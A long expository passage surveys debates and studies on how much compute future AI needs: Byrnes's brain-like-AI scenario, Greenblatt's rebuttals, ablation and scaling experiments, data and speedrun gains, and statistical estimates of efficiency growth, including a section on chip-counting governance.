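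The new method would also take very little compute. In 2023 Byrnes argued that one gaming card could run a human-level AI, and *Foom & Doom 1* extends this to training one from scratch. He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022, or about 2e22 FLOP with GPT-4 as his reference point. He guesses that one gaming card might take many months, but an RTX 4090 would need more than seven years even at the top speed given earlier. He considers ten H100s more realistic and expects them to take a couple of weeks, but they would need 23 days at top speed or 67 days at 35% utilisation. His time estimates don't match his compute estimate very well, but even the 67-day run would cost only about $32,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

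Byrnes's most unusual claim is his guess that once the new method does anything impressive, only 0 to 30 person-years of work will separate it from superintelligence. By his account, crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast scenario from 2025. That is more than 30,000 times his upper figure. The world also changes within months in that scenario, but only because AI systems do an enormous amount of the research, and those systems need chips.

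The 30 person-years don't include the work of reaching the first impressive result, which Byrnes expects to be hard. Language models became useful early because human text gave them human abilities with little extra effort. A system that learns for itself would have to start with no abilities, as AlphaZero did in Go. He thinks anything that could stop it from reaching superintelligence would also stop it from doing intellectual work that language models can't do. After it reached human level, its developers could make it larger, run it faster or copy it a million times. He therefore allows at most about two years between obscurity and superintelligence. Since compute would cost so little, the developers wouldn't need large investors or early revenue.

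We can't infer from the brain how well an incomplete copy of its learning method would work. Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years depends on such copies being nearly useless.

### Why the first version might need a large cluster

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, challenges this assumption in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects researchers to have a weaker version of the new method before the complete one, and to combine it with language models or other existing techniques. He also expects them to get it working first on a very large computer, because extra compute can make up for an inefficient algorithm. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

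Byrnes had asked his critics what obstacle could let the new method do impressive work but keep it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he couldn't think of one. Greenblatt answers that the obstacle is efficiency. An early version might need 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts, and getting from there to the brain's efficiency would take a while. Using the previous section's figure of 6e22 FLOP for a lifetime, training such a version would take 6e25 FLOP, about three times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Several companies can already afford that, but a group with ten H100s would need more than 500 years at 35% utilisation.

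Byrnes replies that neuroscientists have published some 100,000 papers on how the brain works. He thinks that once people understand the brain's method in outline, they could quickly add whatever tricks they were missing. Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely. He points out that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet getting from that core to the current systems took years of research.

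The Chinchilla scaling law, which Byrnes discusses in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), is a simple idea that took a lot of compute to find. It corrected the mistake of using too many parameters for each training token. That mistake lasted partly because exposing it took a series of massive training runs, and partly because it mattered little until models became very large. A researcher with a few chips would have had trouble noticing it. Byrnes answers that a method that needs little compute would also need little compute to test, so researchers could correct such mistakes much faster.

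The two also disagree about Go. Byrnes says that getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and making it strongly superhuman took very little more. Greenblatt estimates that a tenfold increase in compute moved the program up by 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill. Going from a skilled player, at 2 standard deviations above the median, to well beyond the best human, at 7.5, would then take roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute.

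If reaching human level takes 2e22 FLOP, as Byrnes supposes, 300 times as much is 6e24 FLOP, still less than GPT-4 took. But Greenblatt expects AI systems that match top humans to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations from each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the same improvement takes nearly 40,000 times the compute, or about 8e26 FLOP, which is more than Grok 4's estimated total. The answer depends heavily on whether the new method would gain from compute as fast as a Go program did. Byrnes wouldn't accept the lower rate, because it is close to what Greenblatt sees in language models and Byrnes expects the new method to follow different curves. He also expects part of the superhuman ability to come from speed and numbers.

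Imitation might be another way to get useful results early. Greenblatt suggests training a brain-like system on a large amount of the best human data, perhaps with 1e26 FLOP, which would make it useful at a lower level of sophistication. Byrnes thinks this would do more harm than good. He argues that someone who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means, and that an instinct to repeat it in similar situations wouldn't help them understand it. Greenblatt answers that language models do more than repeat, because training on code from many projects makes them better at quite different tasks. Greenblatt has the better evidence on this point, though nobody can test imitation in a brain-like system until someone develops the method for building one.

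One commenter argued that evolution works by small steps, so the brain must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. This seems to support Greenblatt, but another commenter pointed out that people copying a finished design can discover its parts in a different order. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that worked, but a part-by-part copy of a modern one may do nothing until the last part is in place.

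Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance to the full basement scenario, in which a team with less compute than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He excludes worlds where the others are deliberately holding back. His scenario is narrower than the one Byrnes predicts, which allows up to two years. Greenblatt gives about a 10% chance to a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress, or perhaps 400 times the effective compute, before AI can fully automate AI research. He therefore takes large breakthroughs seriously but doubts that they would make large clusters irrelevant.

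### Whether large companies would get there first

An older objection, which Byrnes associates with Christiano, is that somebody would already have found a much better method if one existed, since it would be worth a fortune. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare. But it took people a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases, and the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, remains unsolved despite a long-standing $1 million prize. In the 2026 interview he compared language models to aeroplanes and the new method to a rocket. A heat shield doesn't make an aeroplane fly better, so aeroplane makers have little reason to notice a good one. Similarly, AI companies could overlook an important idea because it doesn't improve their current models.

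The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the leading companies would notice a new paradigm soon enough. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he argues that past paradigms let developers keep scaling after an older approach had stopped using extra compute efficiently. In his view, the leading companies have no reason to risk a switch while language models keep improving. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the alternatives they already have, after which scaling would continue from where it left off. It took five years to get from the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, to ChatGPT, and most of that time went into scaling up. The computers now exist, so he thinks a company could quickly give a new method enough compute to train models the size of a human brain.

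Alexander also estimates how soon a new paradigm might arrive, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will last about as long again. In a simple version, the chance of waiting at least t more years is n/(n + t), where n is the number of years since the last advance. The Transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so this gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the figures are sixteen years and about five. These estimates rest on very little data, and they don't cover how many chips a new method would need.

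Some people who think language models are a dead end also expect to use a lot of compute. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says AI is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer. His remark fits Alexander's forecast better than Byrnes's.

Alexander's argument leaves room for an outsider. If the leading companies ignore new paradigms while language models improve, a small group could well find the next one. Whether the group stays ahead depends on secrecy and on how much the method gains from more chips. Byrnes expects much of the groundwork to appear in public, which would help a company with a million chips catch up. The companies would be too late only if the final steps took very little time and compute, as Byrnes argues and Greenblatt disputes.

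### What Byrnes said about newer models

By February 2026, AI agents could write substantial programs with little help. Byrnes hadn't tried the coding agents but believed the reports. He said he had never made a firm prediction, but would probably have underestimated language models if he had been forced to guess earlier. He also withdrew his old claim that they would "plateau". Chess engines are still getting better at chess, he said, and language models could likewise keep improving while always falling short in certain ways.

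The shortcoming Byrnes stressed most is that language models are weak at building new ideas on top of other new ideas. A model can hold some new ideas in its context window, the text it can use while answering, but most of its knowledge is in its parameters. Byrnes doubts that models can keep updating those parameters with good new knowledge for long without human data to guide them. He thinks they would lock in their own mistakes and get worse. He attributes their success at programming partly to the billions of dollars a year that companies spend on specialised data and practice tasks. This explanation may be right, but it makes his view harder to test, because almost any success could be due to something in the training data.

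*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from the same month, uses the history of language models to answer the claim that new methods improve gradually over many years. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have reduced the compute needed for training by less than a factor of ten since 2018. He counts better data and some other advances separately. If the learning algorithm for language models got close to its best version this quickly, the next paradigm's algorithm might too. He calls the analogy fairly weak evidence and says he has no experience of training language models.

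The same history also counts against him, because by his own account the Transformer's advantage over the design it replaced grew as models got larger. The most important idea in recent AI therefore helped people with big computers most. In July 2026 he added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* saying that where language models did improve through a long series of steps, they did so because they depend on data and compute, and that brain-like AI wouldn't depend on them.

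### What would settle the disagreement

Byrnes suggested some tests of his view in the interview. He guesses that if he spent a year inventing a complicated and very unusual programming language and kept it off the internet, a coding agent would be worse at using it than he would. He also expects a fast language model to do badly if it gets a joystick, an oddly shaped robot and a month to practise without reinforcement learning. Success at such tasks would count against his view, and so would a language model that founded and ran a billion-dollar company alone. But these results would not show that large clusters are necessary, because a method that needs much less compute could still exist.

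The best evidence for Byrnes would be a small system that ran on a few chips, learned a difficult subject almost from scratch and did useful intellectual work that much larger language models couldn't. If it became superhuman within months on the same chips, he would be right about nearly everything. Greenblatt would be right if the first useful version ran on a large cluster, worked alongside language models and took years to become cheap.

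Until then, his view is easier to check than Byrnes's. He counts the huge investment in AI as evidence of about two to one against the sudden scenario, because that scenario gave no reason to expect such investment. Byrnes's theory predicts that the crucial algorithms will look like a minor research topic until shortly before superintelligence, so several more years without a breakthrough would tell us little about whether the theory is right.

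### Rules that count chips

Many proposals for controlling AI rely on finding and monitoring large clusters. Byrnes thinks that knowing where every giant data centre is, and what it is running, would help only slightly. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known, and ten H100s are almost impossible to track. Governments would have to restrict the research itself, which currently consists of people experimenting with small models and publishing the results. He considers such restrictions too unlikely to be worth discussing. He mentions that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but it spread anyway and the courts struck down the restrictions.

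If Greenblatt is right, limits on chips could work for a while, because the first dangerous system would need a cluster large enough to detect. The limits would have to tighten as methods became more efficient. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* observes that many past improvements to language models helped more at larger scale, and takes this as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress will fail without limits on compute.

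The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in 2025 that would require international monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and ban some research into more efficient methods. The threshold is unusually low because nobody knows how much compute is dangerous and better algorithms keep reducing the amount. The ten H100s that Byrnes has in mind would still be under the threshold.

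## Experiments on where efficiency gains come from

How quickly limits on chips would have to tighten depends on where past savings in compute came from. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from statistics on published language models, that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for training by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Their total doesn't show which improvements were responsible, or whether somebody with a small computer would have gained as much. To find out, researchers have to train models with the old methods again.

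### Removing one improvement at a time

In an ablation, researchers remove one improvement from a method, train the model again and see how much worse it gets. They choose a loss that both versions can reach and calculate the improvement's compute-equivalent gain from the compute each version needs to reach it.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. None of the common changes they tested was worth as much as 2x:

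| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87x |
| A better rule for updating the parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67x |
| A better way of marking each token's position (rotary encoding) | 1.44x |
| A better function inside the artificial neurons (SwiGLU) | 1.17x |
| A different schedule for the size of the updates | under 1.05x |

Estimates of progress usually assume that such gains multiply. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" Transformer with four old components at once. If the separately measured gains multiplied, it would have needed 3.55 times the compute of the modern version, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older design it replaced, which processes the tokens in a passage one at a time instead of all at once. Multiplying the separate gains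 gave an expected advantage of 21.7x for the Transformer, but the measured advantage was 7.9x.

Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall with the analogy of putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine would perform worse there than in the car it was built for, so the swap would exaggerate how much newer engines had contributed. The measurements are also rough. Estimating them from individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7x for the retro Transformer and 5.9x for the LSTM, both still well below the predictions.

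Some improvements were too hard to test in such small models. Adding other studies' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token) raises the total from 7.9x to about 76x, which is still 290 times less than 22,000x.

### How the Transformer's advantage grows

A scaling experiment can show whether the missing gains appear only in larger models. Researchers train models of several sizes with each method and fit a curve of loss against compute. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, once the loss that no model can avoid is subtracted. If two methods give parallel lines, the better one saves the same factor of compute at every size, and if its line is steeper, the saving grows as models get larger.

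Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The exponents were 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers are close enough that the newer components seem to help about equally at every size. The LSTM is clearly different. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs an amount that grows as follows:

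LSTM compute ∝ C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067) ≈ C^1.39

Dividing by C gives a gain that grows as C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute makes the Transformer's advantage about 2.4 times as large. The advantage is 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 and 29x at the harder target of 4.4. Extending the curves to the compute developers used in 2017 gives about 77x, fairly close to the 60x Ho and colleagues attribute to the same change.

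Even the 29x figure seems to involve some extrapolation. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, the largest LSTM took about 1e17 FLOP to train, but the fitted LSTM curve doesn't reach a loss of 4.4 until about 8e17 FLOP.

Correcting Kaplan's scaling law also becomes more valuable as training compute grows. Under Kaplan's law, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as many tokens. Under the Chinchilla law, both should grow about threefold. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan. They assumed that the Chinchilla formula for loss is correct and didn't train models to measure the waste. Their formula gives a gain from the correction of 1.2x at 1e20 FLOP, 3.7x at 1.3e22 and about 18x at 1e24. Nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan's advice closely,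 so the historical gain could have been smaller.

Later researchers traced Kaplan's mistake partly to the small size of his models. The LSTM result comes from even smaller models, which is a good reason to be careful with it too.

### Accounting for the 22,000x

For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues assume a training budget of 1.3e22 FLOP, which is where the trend for notable models puts it (the largest models used far more). At that size they estimate:

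- 352x from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's law
- 3.7x from switching to the Chinchilla law
- 2.6x from everything else, including 2x for mixture-of-experts models

Multiplied together, these factors come to about 3,360x. Because they multiply, their shares add up only on a logarithmic scale. The natural logarithms of 352 and 3.7 are 5.86 and 1.31, and that of 3,360 is 8.12, so the two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total. They make up about 72% of the full 22,000x, because a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained.

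Mixture-of-experts models might explain part of that factor. Forethought cites two studies in which their advantage grows with compute, one estimating 7x at 1e22 FLOP and the other 20x at 1e20. Replacing the 2x with 7x would reduce the unexplained factor to below 2, if the models in Ho's statistics used the technique.

The total depends heavily on the measured slopes. If the gap between the Transformer's exponent and the LSTM's were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the measurements at 1e16 FLOP, the total would range from 485x to 35,860x. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930x for the same years. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress is more robust than the total, because it holds when Gundlach and colleagues vary the slopes.

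Ho accepts that this could explain much of what he measured. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he calls it heroic to extrapolate over five orders of magnitude and would like the experiment repeated with more compute. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but very little time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper, which would shrink the largest item in their account.

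Another criticism is that the experiments tested too few ideas. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists many methods in recent Chinese models that the experiments left out. One of the paper's authors replied that the study, like Ho's, stops in mid-2023, so those methods fall outside its scope.

### Who benefited, and compared with what

If these estimates are roughly right, developers with little compute gained much less from the same published research. At 1e16 FLOP, algorithmic progress over the whole period might come to only 20x, less than the 32x hardware gain from a decade of Moore's law. Forethought makes a similar comparison with figures from the first version of the paper. A developer whose compute grew along the historical trend gained 21,400x in efficiency by 2025, while one who stayed at 1e18 FLOP gained 155x, most of it from the switch to Transformers.

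The same effect makes the measured speed of progress depend on the baseline architecture. Suppose a company adopts a mixture-of-experts Transformer and then changes only the size of its training runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its models would appear to become 63% more efficient every year compared with an LSTM, while keeping a constant 2x advantage over an ordinary modern Transformer. Both calculations are correct, but the 63% annual gain would end as soon as the company stopped increasing its training compute.

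The 22,000x trend is hard to use for predicting what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing, because it includes gains that developers got by scaling up a method they already had.

### Which advances a small lab could have found

A method that is most useful on large computers can still be easy to discover on a small one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls an advance "compute-independent" if it reduces the compute needed by about the same factor at every model size, and "compute-dependent" if it helps large models but does little for small ones or even harms them. From published results, it estimates compute-dependent gains of 20x to 50x for the Transformer, 7x to 11x for mixture-of-experts models, and 4.8x to 7x for sparse attention, in which each token looks at only some of the earlier ones. The gains from its compute-independent examples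 are smaller, such as 1.7x for rotary encoding and 1.67x for layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network.

They then trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A figure below 1 means that the change made training less efficient:

| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when running) | 0.67x | 0.93x |
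| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | 3.48x | 1.80x |

FlashAttention makes better use of a chip's memory. It saved almost no operations, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

Sanderson and colleagues see these results as support for their two categories. The compute-dependent methods improved with model size, but neither beat the baseline. The supposedly compute-independent methods lost about half their combined gain when the model doubled in size, which doesn't fit the definition well. All the runs stopped after 50,000 training steps, far short of the roughly 600,000 that the full-size model needs. The experiment is better evidence that gains change with scale than that advances come in two kinds.

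Henry Josephson, one of the paper's authors, draws a stronger conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). He attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent advances and says that developing and validating them took large amounts of compute. He doesn't show how he arrived at 99%. On a logarithmic scale, the published results his team collected give 86% to 89%, close to the share Gundlach and colleagues found.

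Josephson's claim about discovery is harder to accept, at least for the Transformer. By Sanderson and colleagues' figures, the basic version in the original 2017 paper took 3.3e18 FLOP to train and matched the translation performance of an older model that took 7.7e19 FLOP. One H100 at 35% utilisation could repeat the run in less than three hours. The inventors must have used more compute on failed attempts, but a small lab today could easily see that the new design was better. Sanderson and colleagues are more careful than Josephson, and note that researchers often first identify compute-dependent advances in small experiments.

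The Chinchilla correction, which took a series of massive training runs to find, fits Josephson's description better. Reinforcement learning may be another case, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before it can learn from feedback on its successes. Forethought thinks this kind of training probably depends on scale but finds no conclusive evidence. Gundlach and colleagues left out reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training.

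Tom Davidson of Forethought disagreed with Josephson, arguing that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer companies can afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that what leading companies now call a small experiment uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is far more than most outside researchers have, and it may be enough to show which ideas will work at full scale. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

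More compute also makes good ideas easier to recognise. Forethought points out that if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a very badly built one might beat an LSTM by 100x at today's scale, so its inventor would need less skill to notice the advantage. Forecasts of automated AI research depend heavily on how far skilled researchers can make up for a lack of compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

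### How much came from better data

Gundlach and colleagues compared models by their loss on one dataset, so their experiments couldn't measure the gain from choosing a better dataset. They took a rough estimate of that gain, at most 3x, from other studies and left it out of their 3,360x figure.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, scored models on ten fairly easy tests instead. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public dataset, then trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets with up to 1e19 FLOP. The 2019 dataset had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. For the 2025 dataset, a program filtered a much larger collection of web pages, keeping those most likely to improve a model. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by 12x over the period,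 and better recipes by 3.7x.

Patel and Han say that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, because adding their separate effects on the test score predicts most of the results. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap a lot. The combined improvement was 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12x and 3.7x gives 44x. The ablations by Gundlach and colleagues had the same problem, and multiplying separate estimates will exaggerate the total.

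The largest models may benefit less from careful selection. A small model has little capacity to waste on useless text, while a large one can absorb more of it and needs a huge amount of text anyway. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until training on all the text worked best. Patel and Han also suspect that their test undervalues the recipes, because many of the changes are meant to keep very large training runs stable and within memory limits. Their biggest runs used less than a millionth of the compute usually estimated for GPT-4, so those problems would rarely have come up.

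Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had already argued that data was the main cause of efficiency gains, though he saw signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more. He attributes the success of reinforcement learning partly to better data, since the method became practical only once models could earn some reward before that training began. Ho also thinks data explains recent progress better than scale-dependent algorithms do, because models kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little.

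Efficiency gains from better data can also depend on large amounts of compute. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT with 3% of its training compute. This reduction of more than 30x leaves out the compute used to train BERT. A small developer can benefit from distillation only after somebody else has trained the larger model.

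### What people have achieved on eight chips

OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after a three-hour training run on eight H100s that costs $73. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that this saving of about 600x might combine 6x from cheaper hardware, 8x from better data, 5x from better learning algorithms and 2.5x from code that suits the chips better. He hasn't checked these guesses in detail, but they illustrate how training can become much cheaper with only a modest contribution from new algorithms.

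In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest with fixed hardware and data, contestants use eight H100s to train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a set loss as fast as they can. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an early program took 45 minutes in 2024, and contestants had cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025. Wang (2026) reported a record of 77.34 seconds in June 2026, about 35 times faster than the starting point. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes almost all of the gain to using fewer operations and a small part to faster code.

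A factor of 35 in two years is far more than Gundlach and colleagues found for several years of small changes to the Transformer. It shows that an outside group can find large savings without a large cluster. But the contestants started from a fairly plain program and tuned it for one loss, one dataset and one machine. Their gains also slowed, from 15x in the first eight months to about 2.3x in the next 17.

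At least one idea from the contest has worked at a much larger scale. Contestants introduced Muon, a new rule for updating a model's parameters, and the Chinese company Moonshot later used a version of it to train Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot had to add a technique to keep the training stable, but experiments on eight chips had been enough to show that Muon was promising.

At this scale, human labour costs far more than chip time. A record-length run costs about 34 cents at $2 per chip-hour. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in July that each further 1% improvement takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour, enough to pay for about 7,000 such runs.

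AI agents can do some of this work. By April 2026, METR (2026) had counted four recent records set by agents. In July, METR estimated that people achieve more than agents for the same money once the budget exceeds somewhere between $0 and $3,000. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents do about 10,000 runs on another version of the contest. The agents were very good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed records set by humans to keep improving.

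## Statistical estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient

Speedrun contestants can time their progress, but nobody has run such a contest for AI as a whole, so researchers estimate its rate of progress from models that developers trained for other reasons. Using many of these models, they fit an equation that relates performance to compute, data and date. If newer models perform better than older ones of the same size trained on the same amount of data, researchers count the difference as algorithmic progress.

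### Halving every eight months

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, developed this approach for programs that recognise images. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, then used it on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They judged each model by its loss on old collections of text, mostly Wikipedia articles. Their equation adds the date to the Chinchilla scaling law:

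loss = A ÷ (N × e^(aY))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(bY))^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and Y the number of years since a reference date. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. The exponential terms mean that a later model performs as if it had more parameters and data than it does. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, the rates a and b add up to the yearly growth in efficiency.

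Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold reduction each year, which later writers usually round to 3. Extending roughly this trend over the nine years from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of 22,000x, but Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain of even 10,000x between any two actual models.

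Developers' physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same nine years. To separate the contributions of algorithms and scale, Ho and colleagues calculated how much each factor lowers the predicted loss, averaged over every order in which one could add the factors. Algorithms account for about 5% to 40% of the improvement, depending on which models one compares, and larger models and datasets account for the rest. The algorithmic share is about 41% between a network from 2012 and an LSTM from 2016, but only 5% between an early Transformer and GPT-2. As far as the data show, the share fell because spending on compute grew faster, not because algorithmic progress slowed after the Transformer.

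"Algorithms" is a loose label here because the equation can't separate the effects of better methods from those of better data. The equation also leaves out everything developers do to a model after pretraining.

### Whether better labs use more compute

The equation assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption can bias the result in either direction.

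The estimate comes out too low if the labs with the best algorithms also train on the most data. Their models do well for both reasons, but the equation attributes the whole advantage to data. This makes extra data look more useful than it is, so a year of progress seems to be worth less extra data. The estimate comes out too high if labs with better algorithms use less data, perhaps because they don't need as much to beat their competitors.

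Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 paper. When the true rate of progress was 45% a year, the method gave an estimate of 16.5% if good algorithms and large datasets tended to go together (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% if they tended not to (−0.5). He had to assume how much labs differ, and the size of the error depends on that assumption.

Some evidence suggests that the 2024 paper's estimate of the rate of progress is too high. The exponent on data (β in the equation) is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in the paper. If selection bias explains the whole gap, the paper overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. Applying that correction to the overall trend would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the exponents could differ for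 other reasons, such as the size of the models in the data. Ho nevertheless called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in his 2026 article for Epoch AI.

A related problem is that compute and algorithms both improved over time, so it would be hard to tell how much each had contributed even if all labs were equally good.

### Newer estimates from test scores

Pretraining loss has become a poor guide to what models can do, so newer estimates use test scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests and 179 models into a single scale of capability, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

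capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. This avoids part of Whitfill's problem, because the algorithm stays the same within a family. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6x a year.

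That figure depends on only three families of four models each. Llama 2 alone gives 4x a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and the confidence intervals for the three families range from 1x to 50x. The researchers couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. When they followed the models with the highest b instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9x.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) uses a simpler method. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took models' scores from the company Artificial Analysis, which averages their results on ten tests. For each score threshold, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a trend line to them. In the median trend, the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average that gave more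 weight to the thresholds he trusted more was a factor of 57, which he rounded to 60.

The slopes of the lines range from about 2x a year at a score of 50 to 30,000x a year at a score of 45. The line for 45 starts with Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, a difference too large to come from a week of algorithmic progress. Removing Grok 3 still leaves a very steep line, but removing the whole threshold reduces the weighted average from 57x to about 25x. Erdil and Besiroglu had found the same weakness in image recognition, where the halving time was 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and 0.67 months at 88%.

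Scher's estimates for the lowest thresholds have a different problem, which is that they compare GPT-4 with much weaker models. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, even though it scores 21.5. The line for 20 is a fairer comparison, and it falls by 8.6x a year from March 2023 to July 2025, or about 150x in total.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, at first attributed the high estimates to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, two models that used a lot of compute for what they could do. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16x and an average of 44x, so Shah withdrew the claim. Shah still thinks the method overestimates progress, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on tests, but he agreed that 3x is too low for catch-up progress.

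Scher and Shah ended up with fairly similar forecasts. In late 2025, the model in the data that reached a score of 65 with the least compute was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, at an estimated 3.8e24 FLOP. Scher predicted that by September 2026 somebody would match it with about 1.9e23 FLOP (20x less), while Shah predicted 3e23 (13x less). Shah thought even his own number would overstate the real gain in efficiency.

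### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher's estimate measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing ability falls. Forecasts of the best future models depend on frontier progress, which is how much more developers can achieve with a given amount of compute as methods improve. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires knowing how well the methods of 2012 would have worked with modern computing power, and nobody trained those models.

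Catching up can be easier because developers can train on the first model's outputs, copy published methods, or just work with more confidence now that the goal is clearly possible. Ho and colleagues left out models that they knew to be distilled from larger ones, since the larger model's compute isn't counted. Scher kept them in, because developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. That choice seems right for catch-up progress, but it may not explain much of the gap, since including distilled models in the 2025 paper gave similar results, and developers often don't disclose distillation anyway.

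Test scores also capture some of the gains from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss misses. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10x on some science and mathematics tests. Part of that gain comes from using more compute on each answer. In one of Scher's examples, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat a model from 7.5 months earlier despite using about a tenth as much training compute, but it cost more to run because its answers were much longer. A measure that counts only training compute includes the gain but leaves out the higher running cost.

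### Estimates from 2026

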